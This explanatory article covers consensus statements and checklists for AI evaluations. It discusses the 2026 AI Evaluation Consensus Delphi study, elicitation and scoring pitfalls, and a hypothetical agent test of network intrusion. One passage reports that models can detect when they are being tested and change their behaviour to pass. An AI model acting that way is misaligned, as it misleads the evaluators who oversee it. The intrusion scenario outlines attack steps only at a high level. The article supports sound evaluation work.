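# Consensus statements and checklists for AI evaluations: what they require and how to report departures from them

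## What is an AI evaluation, and why do people want a shared minimum for it?

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, or of a product that contains one. Evaluators give the system questions or tasks, record and score what it does, and use the scores to support a claim about what the system can do or how it behaves. The companies that build large models run these tests before release. Government institutes and third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer) also run them. In NPR's autumn 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, said there were a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

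A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, such as finding a weakness in a bank's software. A safety evaluation tests whether the system behaves safely, or whether its safeguards hold when somebody tries to get past them. Readers need to know which kind of evaluation produced a score, because a model's refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen counts as a success in a safety evaluation but as a missing answer in a capability evaluation.

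Evaluators run and report AI tests in incompatible ways, and since 2024 several groups have tried to agree on a minimum. In June 2026 the AI Evaluation Consensus, an expert panel study, listed 27 practices that evaluators should either follow or explain why they skipped.

### From a hundred questions to a release decision

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help someone with no laboratory training work with a dangerous pathogen. The company's evaluators write 100 questions on laboratory biology and give them to the model, which answers 62 correctly. Human experts average 70 on the same questions. The company's rules require extra safeguards before it releases a model at or above expert level. This model scored below that level, so the company releases it without the extra safeguards.

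The company wants to know how much practical help the model gives with dangerous work. That property is the construct, and the score is a proxy for it. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses the term construct validity for the degree to which a test accurately measures its construct. A hundred textbook questions may mostly measure memory for textbooks. A model could score 95 and be useless to a beginner with a contaminated culture, or score 50 and be excellent at the step where beginners fail. If the questions are poorly chosen, careful analysis of the scores afterwards can't correct the problem.

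The evaluators also have to decide what they are testing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify the subject of a test: the system's name and version, the route of access, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the answers are), any tools, and the inference budget (the amount of computing the model may use to answer). Safeguards are also part of what is being tested. If the finished product has a filter that blocks 40 of the 100 questions, and the evaluators count those as wrong, the score drops for reasons unrelated to biology. In its *Issue Brief* of July 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommended testing both the underlying model and the whole system.

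Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training) and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out a model's performance. Small changes in the prompt can change a score substantially. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, collected some early evidence of this in *We need a Science of Evals*, a call to action from around the start of 2024. Anthropic had reported that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Sclar and colleagues had found differences of up to 76 points from the formatting of prompts that included worked examples. That figure is a worst case among open-source models of 2023 and can't be assumed to hold for current models. But even a 5-point shift would cover most of the eight-point gap between 62 and 70 in the invented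 test.

Tools raise a similar problem. The same model might score 74 with a search engine. For the company's question, that score probably still counts as the model's ability, since a real user would have search switched on.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose the model faces harder questions, with a 30 percent chance ($p=0.3$) of being right at each attempt, independently of the others. With one attempt per question, it scores about 30. If the evaluators give credit whenever any of $k$ attempts is right, the chance of credit on each question is $1-(1-p)^k$, so five attempts give a score of about 83. If they require at least three right answers out of five, the score falls to about 16. Real questions vary in difficulty, which usually narrows the spread, but the choice of scoring method can still reverse a ranking. Apollo Research described a case in which Google's Gemini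 Ultra beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, under a new method of combining sampled answers. GPT-4 came out ahead under a plain majority vote over 32 samples.

The score also depends on the scoring rule. If the biology questions offer four options each, guessing earns 25 points in one attempt and about 76 if any of five attempts counts, which is why Reuel and colleagues want benchmark developers to publish the score of a random guesser. Free-text answers avoid the guessing problem but need a grader, and someone must decide whether a protocol with one wrong temperature earns half a mark. In automated evaluations, a language model often does the grading, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Carro and colleagues advise against using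 the tested model or a close relative as the grader, because models tend to favour their own output.

Finally, the meaning of the score depends on the human comparison group. If the company had recruited second-year students who averaged 45, the same 62 would have put the model well above the human level. It also matters whether the humans had an hour or a week, and whether they could search the web. In *Position*, a paper on human baselines, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argued that comparisons of this kind need more rigour and more openness before they mean much. On assessing risk, the Frontier Model Forum said that in many cases evaluators should measure what a system adds beyond what a web search already provides.

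So the company could have reached the opposite release decision without changing the model, just by switching on search or picking a different group of humans. Real developers use rules of this type. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that leading developers have tied their own deployment decisions to internal capability thresholds. In a test for dangerous capability, a low score is convenient, and weak elicitation produces low scores even when evaluators have no bad intent and simply stop trying early. Apollo Research pointed out that such tests often aim at an upper bound on what a model can do, so a better prompting technique found a month later can overturn a reassuring result.

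The public sees only one line about the biology test, in the company's model report (which many developers call a "system card"): the model scored 62 percent and experts scored 70. Readers cannot tell from that line how many prompts the evaluators tried or who the experts were, and a third-party evaluator could not repeat the test. A shared minimum could require evaluators to choose the prompt and the number of attempts deliberately and to report those choices. It would not have to prescribe the right choices, and probably could not. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government's innovation department, describes the aim as giving others enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use a result.

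### Five kinds of document

The texts that try to set such a minimum differ in kind, and people often confuse them.

| Kind of document | What it settles | In the biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus statement | What a defined group agreed on, by a stated procedure | "Most of the panel held that evaluators should define the construct first" |
| Checklist of practices | What evaluators should do | Try several prompts; fix the number of attempts |
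| Reporting guideline | What evaluators should disclose | Name the prompts, the attempts and the human group |
| Formal technical standard | Requirements that a recognised standards body has adopted through its own procedure | An auditor checks the test against the adopted text |
| Operating conditions for evaluators | The terms between the evaluator and the company | Days of access, model version, control over the final report |

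One text can fit two rows. The AI Evaluation Consensus, for example, is a consensus statement by origin and a checklist by content. The most serious confusion is probably between a checklist of practices and a reporting guideline. A company that used one prompt, one attempt and three students as its human group can fully satisfy a reporting guideline by reporting those facts. Reporting them doesn't improve the test, but it lets readers see that the test is poor.

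The word "standard" is also confusing, because authors use it for texts that no standards body has adopted. Even a standards agency publishes guidance that evaluators can ignore. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology mentioned in a news item, NIST (2026), that its AI centre had released draft best practices for automated benchmark tests for public comment.

Standards for operating conditions do not cover the quality of an evaluation's questions. The best-known set, AEF-1, covers access to the model, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators should recuse themselves, according to Dave and colleagues. In a case described by NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. In its disclosure, SecureBio compared this with the AEF-1 text,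 under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work and ultimately got four business days. Readers can use that disclosure to judge how much weight to give the results, which most model reports do not let them do.

### How the idea of a minimum took shape

Apollo Research's call gave the movement its early vocabulary. It used aviation to show how a technical field matures. Pioneers mainly wanted to get off the ground, informal agreement on good practice developed from about 1920 to 1950, and formal standards with statistical backing followed after about 1960. Apollo Research described tests for dangerous capabilities in language models as still at a very early stage. It raised two questions that any list of practices would have to address: whether a test measures the right quantity, and how far anyone can trust the result. It did not offer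 such a list itself.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2024 contained a short, general list of recommendations. Besides the advice on systems, prompts and marginal risk, it recommended consulting subject experts and testing under both ordinary use and deliberate attack. The Forum also suggested publishing some test questions and withholding the rest, because publishing all of them can spread hazardous information and let the questions leak into later training data. The concern is real, but the brief drew on interviews and workshops with experts from the Forum's own member firms, whose models are being tested.

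Later in 2024, Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, derived 46 quality criteria, and scored 24 benchmarks, which are public test sets for comparing models. For 14 of the benchmarks, the creators had neither run a model more than once nor reported any statistical uncertainty. For 17, they provided no easy script for reproducing the original results. MMLU scored lowest, with 5.5 points out of 15, while GPQA, a set of hard science questions, scored 11.0. Developers had been reporting results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. The study also produced a checklist for minimum benchmark quality. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that giving all criteria equal weight lets a benchmark's creators collect points on the easy ones, and that the scores do not show whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

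The reporting checklist by Wei and colleagues followed in July 2025, and STREAM and AEF-1 appeared the same year. In February 2026, an international network of government AI institutes published its consensus areas. The AI Evaluation Consensus came out in June, and the network's best-practice document, NAAIMES (2026), came out in July.

### Why demand grew in 2026

Methodologists had wanted better tests for years, but in 2026 the results began to matter more to people outside their field. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, a paper from February of that year, describes evaluation as part of decision-making, with results determining whether a company deploys a system, widens its use or rolls it back. Outsiders must therefore be able to audit the results. Without traceable records, accountability becomes informal judgement and justification after the fact.

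After a series of incidents in which AI systems acted improperly or in ways their developers had not expected, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would expand their work with outside evaluators. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

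Auditors need a standard to audit against, but evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what goes into their reports. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed the rush to the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate the terms. A shared minimum would give an evaluator a standard to cite when a company offers four days. It would not give the evaluator any power to refuse, and Kokotajlo wants legal mandates.

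Independence is the other point of contention. Accenture already has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools in companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess and to keep full editorial control. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned in the same month that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. In November, Avani Desai discussed who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026). She has an interest in the question because she heads an audit firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Two days later, independence within government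 also came into question when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried a report that staff of a US centre for AI safety, nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House.

An evaluator could follow every practice on an agreed checklist and still reach the wrong conclusion. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may change their behaviour to pass. Even so, Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models, and people will use them to make decisions while these problems remain.

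Those decisions now have deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of 4 December 2026, gives the timetable that the White House announced after meeting the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place. The report names no shared checklist for the auditors to use.

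## How was the 2026 expert consensus reached, and how strong is it?

The AI Evaluation Consensus is a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts rated a list of practices in rounds. In this method, each expert first rates the items alone, then sees how the group answered and rates them again. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s, and medical researchers now often use it to write guidelines on questions that trials have not settled.

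*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an example of a Delphi study, with 272 experts. In September 2025 the experts gave numerical ratings and, if they wished, written reasons. In October the researchers showed them histograms of everyone's ratings and the anonymized reasons, and the experts could change their answers. The researchers repeated this step in November.

The method keeps senior or talkative people from dominating. A junior auditor can disagree with the head of a laboratory without knowing it, and nobody has to back down in front of colleagues. The written reasons give one person with a good argument a chance to persuade the rest.

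But ratings can also converge because people drift towards the majority or dissenters stop answering. Suppose 100 people rate a practice in the first round and 60 favour it. If 20 of the other 40 skip the second round, support rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Readers therefore need to know how many people answered in each round and who dropped out.

In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) say that traditional consensus methods also burden the panel, oversimplify its views and lose the conditions that experts attach to their judgments. Speed and Metwally were proposing an alternative, so they had a reason to stress these faults, but the point about conditions does apply to AI evaluations. A rating scale makes an expert give one answer, even though the expert may think that a trial run is essential for a benchmark that a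 hundred laboratories will use and a waste of time in a four-day check before a release.

### From 748 papers to 32 candidate practices

The Delphi panel could rate only the candidates its organisers supplied, which came from a literature review published as an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluation Cards* proposes a format for reporting evaluation results, and the review was used for both that format and the expert panel. The paper's co-authors include Andrea Loehr, who gives Evals Consensus as her affiliation, and David Manheim. Manheim is head of methodology at AI Evaluation Consensus, according to the notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*.

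The team preregistered the review, depositing its plan in advance. On 1 June 2025 it searched Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv. It took 612 papers from arXiv and the top 50 of more than 100,000 Google Scholar results. A search with Elicit, an AI research tool, added 50 more. Experts suggested 27 papers, and the team found 9 through citations. This made 748 papers in total.

Screening by title and abstract left 103 papers. The team read those in full and removed 48, half of them because they were too narrow. After it deleted three duplicates, 52 remained.

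The expert suggestions had a large influence on this set. All 27 passed the first screening, as did the 9 papers from citations, but only 42 of the 612 arXiv papers did. Expert suggestions and citations together supplied 36 of the 103 papers the team read in full. The experts were people and organisations that had already published on evaluation standards, so the review partly collected the views of people who write checklists. Reuel, Chim and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour well-known work over marginal perspectives, and say they asked a variety of experts to reduce the bias.

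Asking experts made sense because the arXiv search could miss relevant studies. It covered only titles, and looked for "evaluation" or "audit" together with terms such as "AI" or "model". The 2024 study that scored 24 benchmarks is among the 52, but that search would have missed it because its title contains neither "evaluation" nor "audit".

The team extracted 730 recommendations from these papers, keeping the original wording and leaving contradictions in place. Reviewers then labelled each one by the evaluation stage it concerned, what it applied to and its purpose. For example, they linked advice on data contamination (test questions appearing in a model's training data) to the choice of data, reliability and robustness.

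The review reports high agreement between the two people who did the labelling, measured by Cohen's kappa. That statistic corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two reviewers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label occurs. On the broadest label (evaluation, audit, governance or other), they agreed on 96.7 percent of items. But 82 percent of the items concerned evaluation, so they would have agreed on about 69 percent by chance. The formula gives a kappa of 0.895. The other single-choice labels had kappas of 0.865 and 0.870, which are still very high.

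One instruction in the codebook, the team's guide to labelling, may have raised these figures. Reviewers were to flag a label that seemed incorrect, but to leave it alone if another label merely seemed reasonable too. The paper describes the two reviewers as working independently, but that instruction suits someone checking existing labels. If the second reviewer saw the first one's labels, kappa is high partly because the second reviewer left acceptable labels unchanged. In either case, kappa measures how consistently the reviewers applied the labels, not whether the advice is good.

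The codebook was also written too late to be in a plan deposited before the June search. GPT-5.2, a language model, produced the first draft on 12 December 2025, and the team had a corrected version ten days later. The review does disclose one minor deviation. It excluded a Chinese-language paper that the team could not read, a case the preregistered plan had no rule for. Machine translation suggested that the paper was too narrow anyway.

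The team reduced 730 recommendations to a list short enough to rate. It first derived 11 categories from seven existing frameworks for running evaluations, then asked experts for comments and merged the categories into five: design, preparation, execution, later upkeep and reporting. The final list had 32 practices, each with two to five sub-items. Twelve concern design, and only three concern execution.

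That balance reflects the literature. Reporting and transparency came up in 44 percent of the recommendations, while the tools and technical set-up for running a test came up in 2 percent. Reuel, Chim and colleagues conclude that authors mostly see the weaknesses of AI evaluation as failures of disclosure. Another explanation is that it is easier to write general advice about disclosure. A panel that rates a list built from this literature will spend much of its time on disclosure, even if the worst mistakes happen elsewhere.

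The review also left out tests of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools, because good practice for such tests had only begun to develop. According to the review, most of the recommendations will probably apply to agents as well. That seems plausible for advice such as defining what a test measures, but it is less obvious for the details of logging and scoring, because an agent can take hundreds of steps and a mistake in its working environment can ruin a run.

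### What the panel agreed on

In two rounds, 121 people from four groups rated the practices and sub-items. The groups were academics and civil society; AI companies and industry; auditors and third-party evaluators; and government institutes and regulators. The results come from the organisers' summary in the thread announcing the list, and outsiders cannot recompute the vote from it.

Of the 32 practices, 27 reached consensus, one was trending towards inclusion, three remained contested and one had no consensus. Of the 109 sub-items, 73 reached consensus. The appendix to *Evaluation Cards* lists only 108 sub-items, so the panel probably rated a slightly different version from the published one.

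The panel reached consensus on 84 percent of the general practices and 67 percent of the sub-items that detail them. Five practices and 36 sub-items fell short. In the published list, only three practices have five sub-items and none has more, so any five practices cover at most 23 sub-items, or 24 if the panel's version added one. At least 12 of the sub-items without consensus must therefore belong to practices that the panel accepted, so an evaluator can follow an agreed practice and still find that the experts disagreed about how to carry it out.

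The groups disagreed about giving an evaluation a trial run, or pilot, and about readiness checks that outsiders can verify before the main run. Both delay the results. A third-party evaluator with four days of access, as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra model, has little time for a pilot. A company that spends months building its own test has more time, but may not want outsiders to inspect the questions and scoring code before the main run.

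The wording of the second practice may also have divided people. It combined an analysis plan written in advance with readiness checks that outsiders can verify, so someone who wanted the plan but saw no need for outside checks could not express that in a single rating. The sub-items separated some of these demands, so the votes on them are a better guide to what people objected to. A later section covers the longer-running argument over publishing plans in advance.

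### Two thresholds, and what they let through

The organisers set two levels of agreement. A practice had broad consensus if at least 50 percent of the people in every group rated it positively. It had strong consensus if more than 70 percent did so in two or more groups. As worded, strong consensus does not require broad consensus, and some practices would be classified differently if it did. The ratings in this table are invented.

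| Positive ratings in the four groups (%) | Average of the groups (%) | Broad? | Strong, if that rule stands alone? | Strong, if it also requires broad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 / 51 / 71 / 72 | 61.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 69 / 69 / 69 / 69 | 69 | Yes | No | No |
| 95 / 95 / 95 / 45 | 82.5 | No | Yes | No |
| 71 / 71 / 10 / 10 | 40.5 | No | Yes | No |

The practice in the first row has both broad and strong consensus, although nearly half of each of two groups did not rate it positively. The practice in the second row has more support on average but only broad consensus. The result for the third row depends on whether strong consensus requires broad consensus. If it does, the practice has no consensus, even though three groups favour it almost unanimously. If it doesn't, the practice has strong consensus, even though most of one group does not support it.

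The stand-alone reading is hard to defend for the last row, where nine out of ten people in half the groups did not support the practice. The organisers may well have meant the strong level to build on the broad one, but the published definitions leave this open. Until that is clear, anyone citing a "strong consensus" should look for the four percentages behind it.

Counting by group, rather than across the whole panel, can keep a small group's objections from disappearing in the total. Suppose the panel had only 11 regulators and 110 other members, and 95 percent of the others but only 5 of the regulators favoured a practice. About 90 percent of the whole panel would support it, so a rule based on the total would easily pass it. Under the broad rule, the six unconvinced regulators would block it. That is a lot of power for six people, but their objections matter because regulators may have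 to use the list.

*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) used a Delphi process on testing AI for surgery and kept only items with agreement above 80 percent. The panel began with 60 experts, of whom 30 percent had clinical expertise and 75 percent technical expertise, with some overlap. If a panel with that mix pooled its votes, an item could pass with almost two-thirds of the clinical experts against it. A 50 percent threshold within each group would expose that split.

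Even so, 50 percent is a low threshold for a consensus. CHAI (2024), a coalition that writes guidance on AI in health care, also used 50 percent for its checklist, but counted only the top rating, "Extremely Important", which is usually harder to get than a positive rating. Items could also get onto CHAI's checklist after a second round of discussion.

The study of AI risks applied a stricter test to some of its questions. At least 90 percent of the answers had to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60 percent had to fall exactly on it. Suppose 52 percent of a panel rates a practice four and 48 percent rates it two. The median is four, so the practice fails both parts of the test even though a majority rated it positively. The test measures only how closely people agree, so a panel could also reach consensus that a practice is unimportant.

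The low threshold is easier to accept because evaluators may skip a practice if they explain why. A bare majority in each group seems enough to justify asking for an explanation, though it would be a poor basis for a legal duty. Writing explanations takes time, however, and if half of a group doubts that a practice is useful, its members will probably write many of them.

### The people behind the percentages

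With 121 people in four groups, the average group has about 30 members, but the groups need not be equal. In a group of 10, one person moves the result by ten points. Suppose 60 percent of the people who could have joined each group favour a practice, and the organisers draw $n$ members for each group at random. If $X$ is the number in one group who favour the practice, the chance of broad consensus is

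$$P(\text{broad})=P(X\ge n/2)^4,\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(n,\,0.6).$$

The practice passes about 66 percent of the time with 30 people in each group, but only about 48 percent with 10. Small groups make it more likely to meet the 70 percent rule, because extreme results are more common in them. The same practice would exceed 70 percent in two or more groups about 5 percent of the time with groups of 30, and about 13 percent with groups of 10. So a slightly different panel could have changed the result for a practice close to either threshold.

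Real panels are not random samples, which probably matters more than the arithmetic. People who agree to rate more than a hundred items about evaluation practice are likely to care about it. That would raise the ratings for all items, and adding more people of the same kind would not correct it. Knowing how many people the organisers invited and how many accepted would help readers judge the size of the problem.

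The groups are broad enough that "AI companies and industry" can include both the developer of a frontier model and a firm that only buys one. If 5 of 15 developers and 12 of 15 other company staff favour a practice, it passes with 57 percent support in the group, even though two-thirds of the developers, who would have to do the work, do not support it.

Participants did not speak for their employers. This probably made their answers more honest, because an engineer could favour a practice that the company's lawyers would reject. A positive majority in the industry group shows what some people in industry consider good practice, but it does not commit their companies to following it.

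Staff at Anthropic declined to take part, which is different from voting against the list. One company's absence would not change many percentages in a panel of 121, but Anthropic is one of the few developers whose tests of frontier models the list would cover. The industry group's ratings therefore lack the judgement of people who run some of the most important evaluations, and it would be inaccurate to cite the list as endorsed by staff at all the leading developers.

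In their guidance for reporting consensus studies, medical researchers ask organisers to describe their materials, funding, staff and procedures so that readers can decide how far to trust the result. The AI Evaluation Consensus does this well for its first stage. It publishes the search, the reasons for excluding papers, the codebook and the wording of the candidates, although links to the underlying data were removed to keep the paper anonymous. A full account of the vote would add the group sizes and dropout in each round, each group's ratings of every item, and any changes to the organisers' plan. With those figures, outsiders could apply a stricter threshold and see how many of the 27 practices still meet it.

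Better reporting would not show whether the practices work. The 52 papers are mostly frameworks, recommendations and position papers, and Reuel, Chim and colleagues did not formally assess how certain the evidence behind them was. They say their codebook is for categorising recommendations and does not endorse them. The panel then added expert judgement, which is useful where experiments are scarce. But some of the experts may have learned what they know from the same papers, in which case their agreement is not fully independent of the review.

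Evaluators could test some of the practices directly. To test piloting, they could give two teams the same question about a model, let only one run a pilot, and compare how many scoring errors each team finds after the main run. The evaluators and companies who disagreed about piloting would learn more from that comparison than from a third round of ratings.

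## What do the agreed practices require, from design to publication?

Reuel and colleagues printed the 32 practices that went to the panel, with sub-items and explanatory questions for each. Their list is the candidate framework from which the panel worked, so nobody should cite it as the agreed list. In announcing the result, the organisers described the practices that fell short, and their descriptions match five of the candidates:

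- preregistering the design
- an analysis plan with readiness checks that outsiders can verify
- data partitioning and holdouts (test material that evaluators keep back so that nobody can tune a model to it)
- piloting and baselines
- a task summary before use

The other 27 therefore passed. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit that lent David Manheim to the project, reported in its mid-2026 update that the paper with the results was still in preparation.

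All five candidates that fell short concern work done before the main run, when nobody knows the result. Four of them were among the eight candidates for the last stage before the run, while every candidate on running, maintaining and publishing an evaluation passed. The agreed practices therefore demand more of what evaluators report afterwards than of what they commit to beforehand. Most of the 32 agreed practices also involve explaining, reporting or documenting something, so many of them work like items in a reporting guideline.

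Suppose an outside team wants to test whether a new model can complete a multi-step network intrusion. The team builds ten simulated company networks. In each run, the model starts with one employee's stolen password and must map the network, find a weakness, take over a second machine, gain administrator rights and copy a marked file from a protected database. The model works through a scaffold, software that lets it issue commands, read the output and keep notes. The team plans five runs on each network, 50 in all.

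Tests of agents are a hard case for the list of 32 practices, because the literature review behind it left them out. The NAAIMES document also refers evaluators elsewhere for guidance on scaffold design, agent reliability and the configuration of sandboxes (the sealed environments in which agents run).

### Design: the decision, the claim and the attacker

Evaluators start by recording who built the test, who will run it, who should use the result and which decision depends on it. In the example, the developer has said it will restrict access if the model completes at least 25 percent of the runs. Without a written threshold, managers could decide that a result of 30 percent was low.

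A dated memo proves this only if readers trust the date. The team can publish a hash of the memo, a short fingerprint computed from its text, and release the memo later. Anyone can then recompute the hash, which will almost certainly differ if somebody has changed a word. Reuel and colleagues mention hashes as a way to make non-public plans checkable. This approach suits tests whose details could help attackers.

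The team then defines its construct. "Cyber capability" is too broad, because a model could be excellent at finding bugs in source code and still get stuck on the second machine of a network. A usable definition is the ability to carry an intrusion from a first password to stolen data, without human help, on an unfamiliar network. The team also writes out the claim that a high score would support: with this scaffold and this computing budget, the model can complete intrusions of small company networks that are unmonitored and contain known weaknesses. Writing the claim first makes it harder to turn a narrow result into a broad headline. The team's evidence is the dated definition and a map that links each of the five steps to part of the construct.

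Benchmark developers often skip this work. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. The experts looked at what each benchmark's developers claimed to measure, which tasks they used and how they scored the answers. About half of the benchmarks were meant to measure a property with an unclear or contested definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Roughly a quarter relied on convenience sampling, which means using questions that are easy to obtain. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models.

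Convenience sampling can distort a score without anybody noticing. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is poor evidence that a model can handle large numbers. The intrusion team would make a similar mistake if it borrowed its networks from hacking competitions, because competition designers make sure that every puzzle has a solution, while real networks contain many machines that don't help an attacker get any further.

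Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations for benchmark developers:

- define the property
- measure that property and nothing else
- choose representative tasks
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination
- compare models statistically
- analyse errors
- argue explicitly that the test is valid

Reuel and colleagues used the review as one of seven source frameworks, and each of the eight has a counterpart among their candidates. The review covers published conference benchmarks, so its percentages may not hold for companies' private tests for dangerous capabilities.

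The "nothing else" requirement is probably the hardest of these to meet with an agent. If the scaffold cuts off long command output, the model may miss a line it needs, and the score then partly measures the scaffold. Reuel and colleagues warn that a construct validated for humans may not apply to AI systems, which is a problem for tests designed for people. A professional exam can sample a few skills because a person who can take over an administrator's account has almost certainly mastered the simpler ones. An evaluator can't assume that about a model, which may take over the account and then lose track of which machine it is on.

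The threat model connects the score to harm. The team names the attacker (a criminal with basic computer skills and one stolen password), the target (a firm of 50 people without security staff) and the damage (theft of customer records). Readers need these details to know how much a completed run should worry them. A model that completes 30 percent of such intrusions may be no use to a government hacking unit but would greatly help a beginner who could not have completed any. The evidence for this step is the written scenario, the comments of the security specialists who reviewed it, and any objections the team rejected.

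Evaluators should also write down what the test leaves out. The simulated networks have no defenders and no employees who might notice a strange login, and the team placed the weaknesses there on purpose. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, stated limits of this kind for its own results. According to Reuel and colleagues, it called the results preliminary and only a "partial assessment" of one model version at one time.

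The team could add live defenders to make the test more realistic, but the result would then also depend on how well the defenders performed that day. Anka Reuel told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds many more sources of variance. The candidate framework therefore has evaluators explain such trade-offs but doesn't prescribe a choice.

Before finalizing the networks, the team asks a specialist who did not build them to complete each intrusion by hand. This reveals any network with no working route to the database, on which every model would fail. The specialist's solution, stored with the network's version number, is good evidence that the check took place.

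### What does a score of 24 percent mean?

A metric needs an explanation of what it counts, what its lowest and highest values mean, and how the evaluators combined the runs. Suppose the model gets through each step with probability $q$, independently of the others, and a run ends at the first failure. Then

$$P(\text{complete})=q^5,\qquad E(\text{steps})=\sum_{i=1}^{5}q^i .$$

With $q=0.75$, the model completes about 24 percent of its runs and an average of 2.3 of the five steps (46 percent). If the team counts a network as breached when at least one of its five runs succeeds, the expected score is about 74 percent. All three figures describe the same model, but only the 24 percent completion rate can be compared with the developer's 25 percent threshold.

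The choice also affects how progress appears. If a later model gets through each step with probability 0.9, it completes 59 percent of its runs, while the share of steps rises only from 46 to 74 percent. A team that reports only complete intrusions could see almost no progress for several model generations and then a sudden jump. Counting steps gives earlier warning, but a model that always gets stuck before the database hasn't stolen anything. The intrusion team therefore bases the decision on complete runs, reports steps separately, and keeps the scoring code as its record.

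Two more design practices cover uncertainty and statistical analysis. With only ten networks, the team should report a range around its completion rate and say how it chose the number of runs.

### Before the run: scoring and human comparison

The team has to decide what counts as success before it sees any answers. A short program checks whether the marked file has reached a collection point. The file contains a random string that changes with every run, so the model cannot supply it from memory. The rubric, or written scoring guide, also covers awkward cases. If the model guesses the administrator's password and skips the second machine, the run counts as a complete intrusion because a real attacker would have succeeded too. If the model finds the string in a file the evaluators left behind, the run doesn't count, and a refusal gets its own category.

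Without such rules, the person doing the scoring can score every doubtful run to favor the result the team wants. The dated rubric and a list of later changes to it let readers check for this.

Judging the intermediate steps takes more interpretation, and the team uses a language model as the judge to read the logs and mark the steps. Reuel and colleagues want evaluators to report the judge's model, prompt and settings, and to test it against independent checks. Here two specialists mark 50 of the step judgements without seeing the automatic marks, and the judge matches their agreed answer on 46. If the four disagreements all concern the same step, they matter more than the overall agreement rate. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a monthly newsletter edited by Zack Tidler, pointed to growing evidence that judge errors can make benchmark scores appear to plateau.

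Wei and colleagues drew on research in measurement theory and AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting comparisons between models and people. They then used it to review how researchers had gathered and described 115 human baselines (results from people on the same test) in evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between models and people robustly, even though developers often claim "super-human" performance. The review does not show how many of the published comparisons would reverse with better baselines.

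This could easily happen in the intrusion test. Testing people is expensive, so the team hires ten professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks and find weaknesses, and gives them only the five easier networks. Seven of the ten finish. The model completes 15 of its 50 runs, or 30 percent, so a journalist could report that humans are more than twice as good. But on the five networks the testers tried, the model completes 13 of 25 runs, or 52 percent. Most of the gap came from giving the model harder networks, and the rest is uncertain because there were only ten testers.

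Other conditions can also bias the comparison. The testers had eight hours, while the model had a limit on how much text it could process, and there is no natural way to convert one limit into the other. A flat fee gives a tester little reason to spend the last two hours on a difficult server. The team needs to keep the recruitment criteria, the pay, the instructions and each person's result. Human comparison is a sub-item of the practice on defining correct answers and is marked "if relevant", so an evaluator who makes no claim about human performance can leave it out.

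### Before the run: contamination and signs of a test

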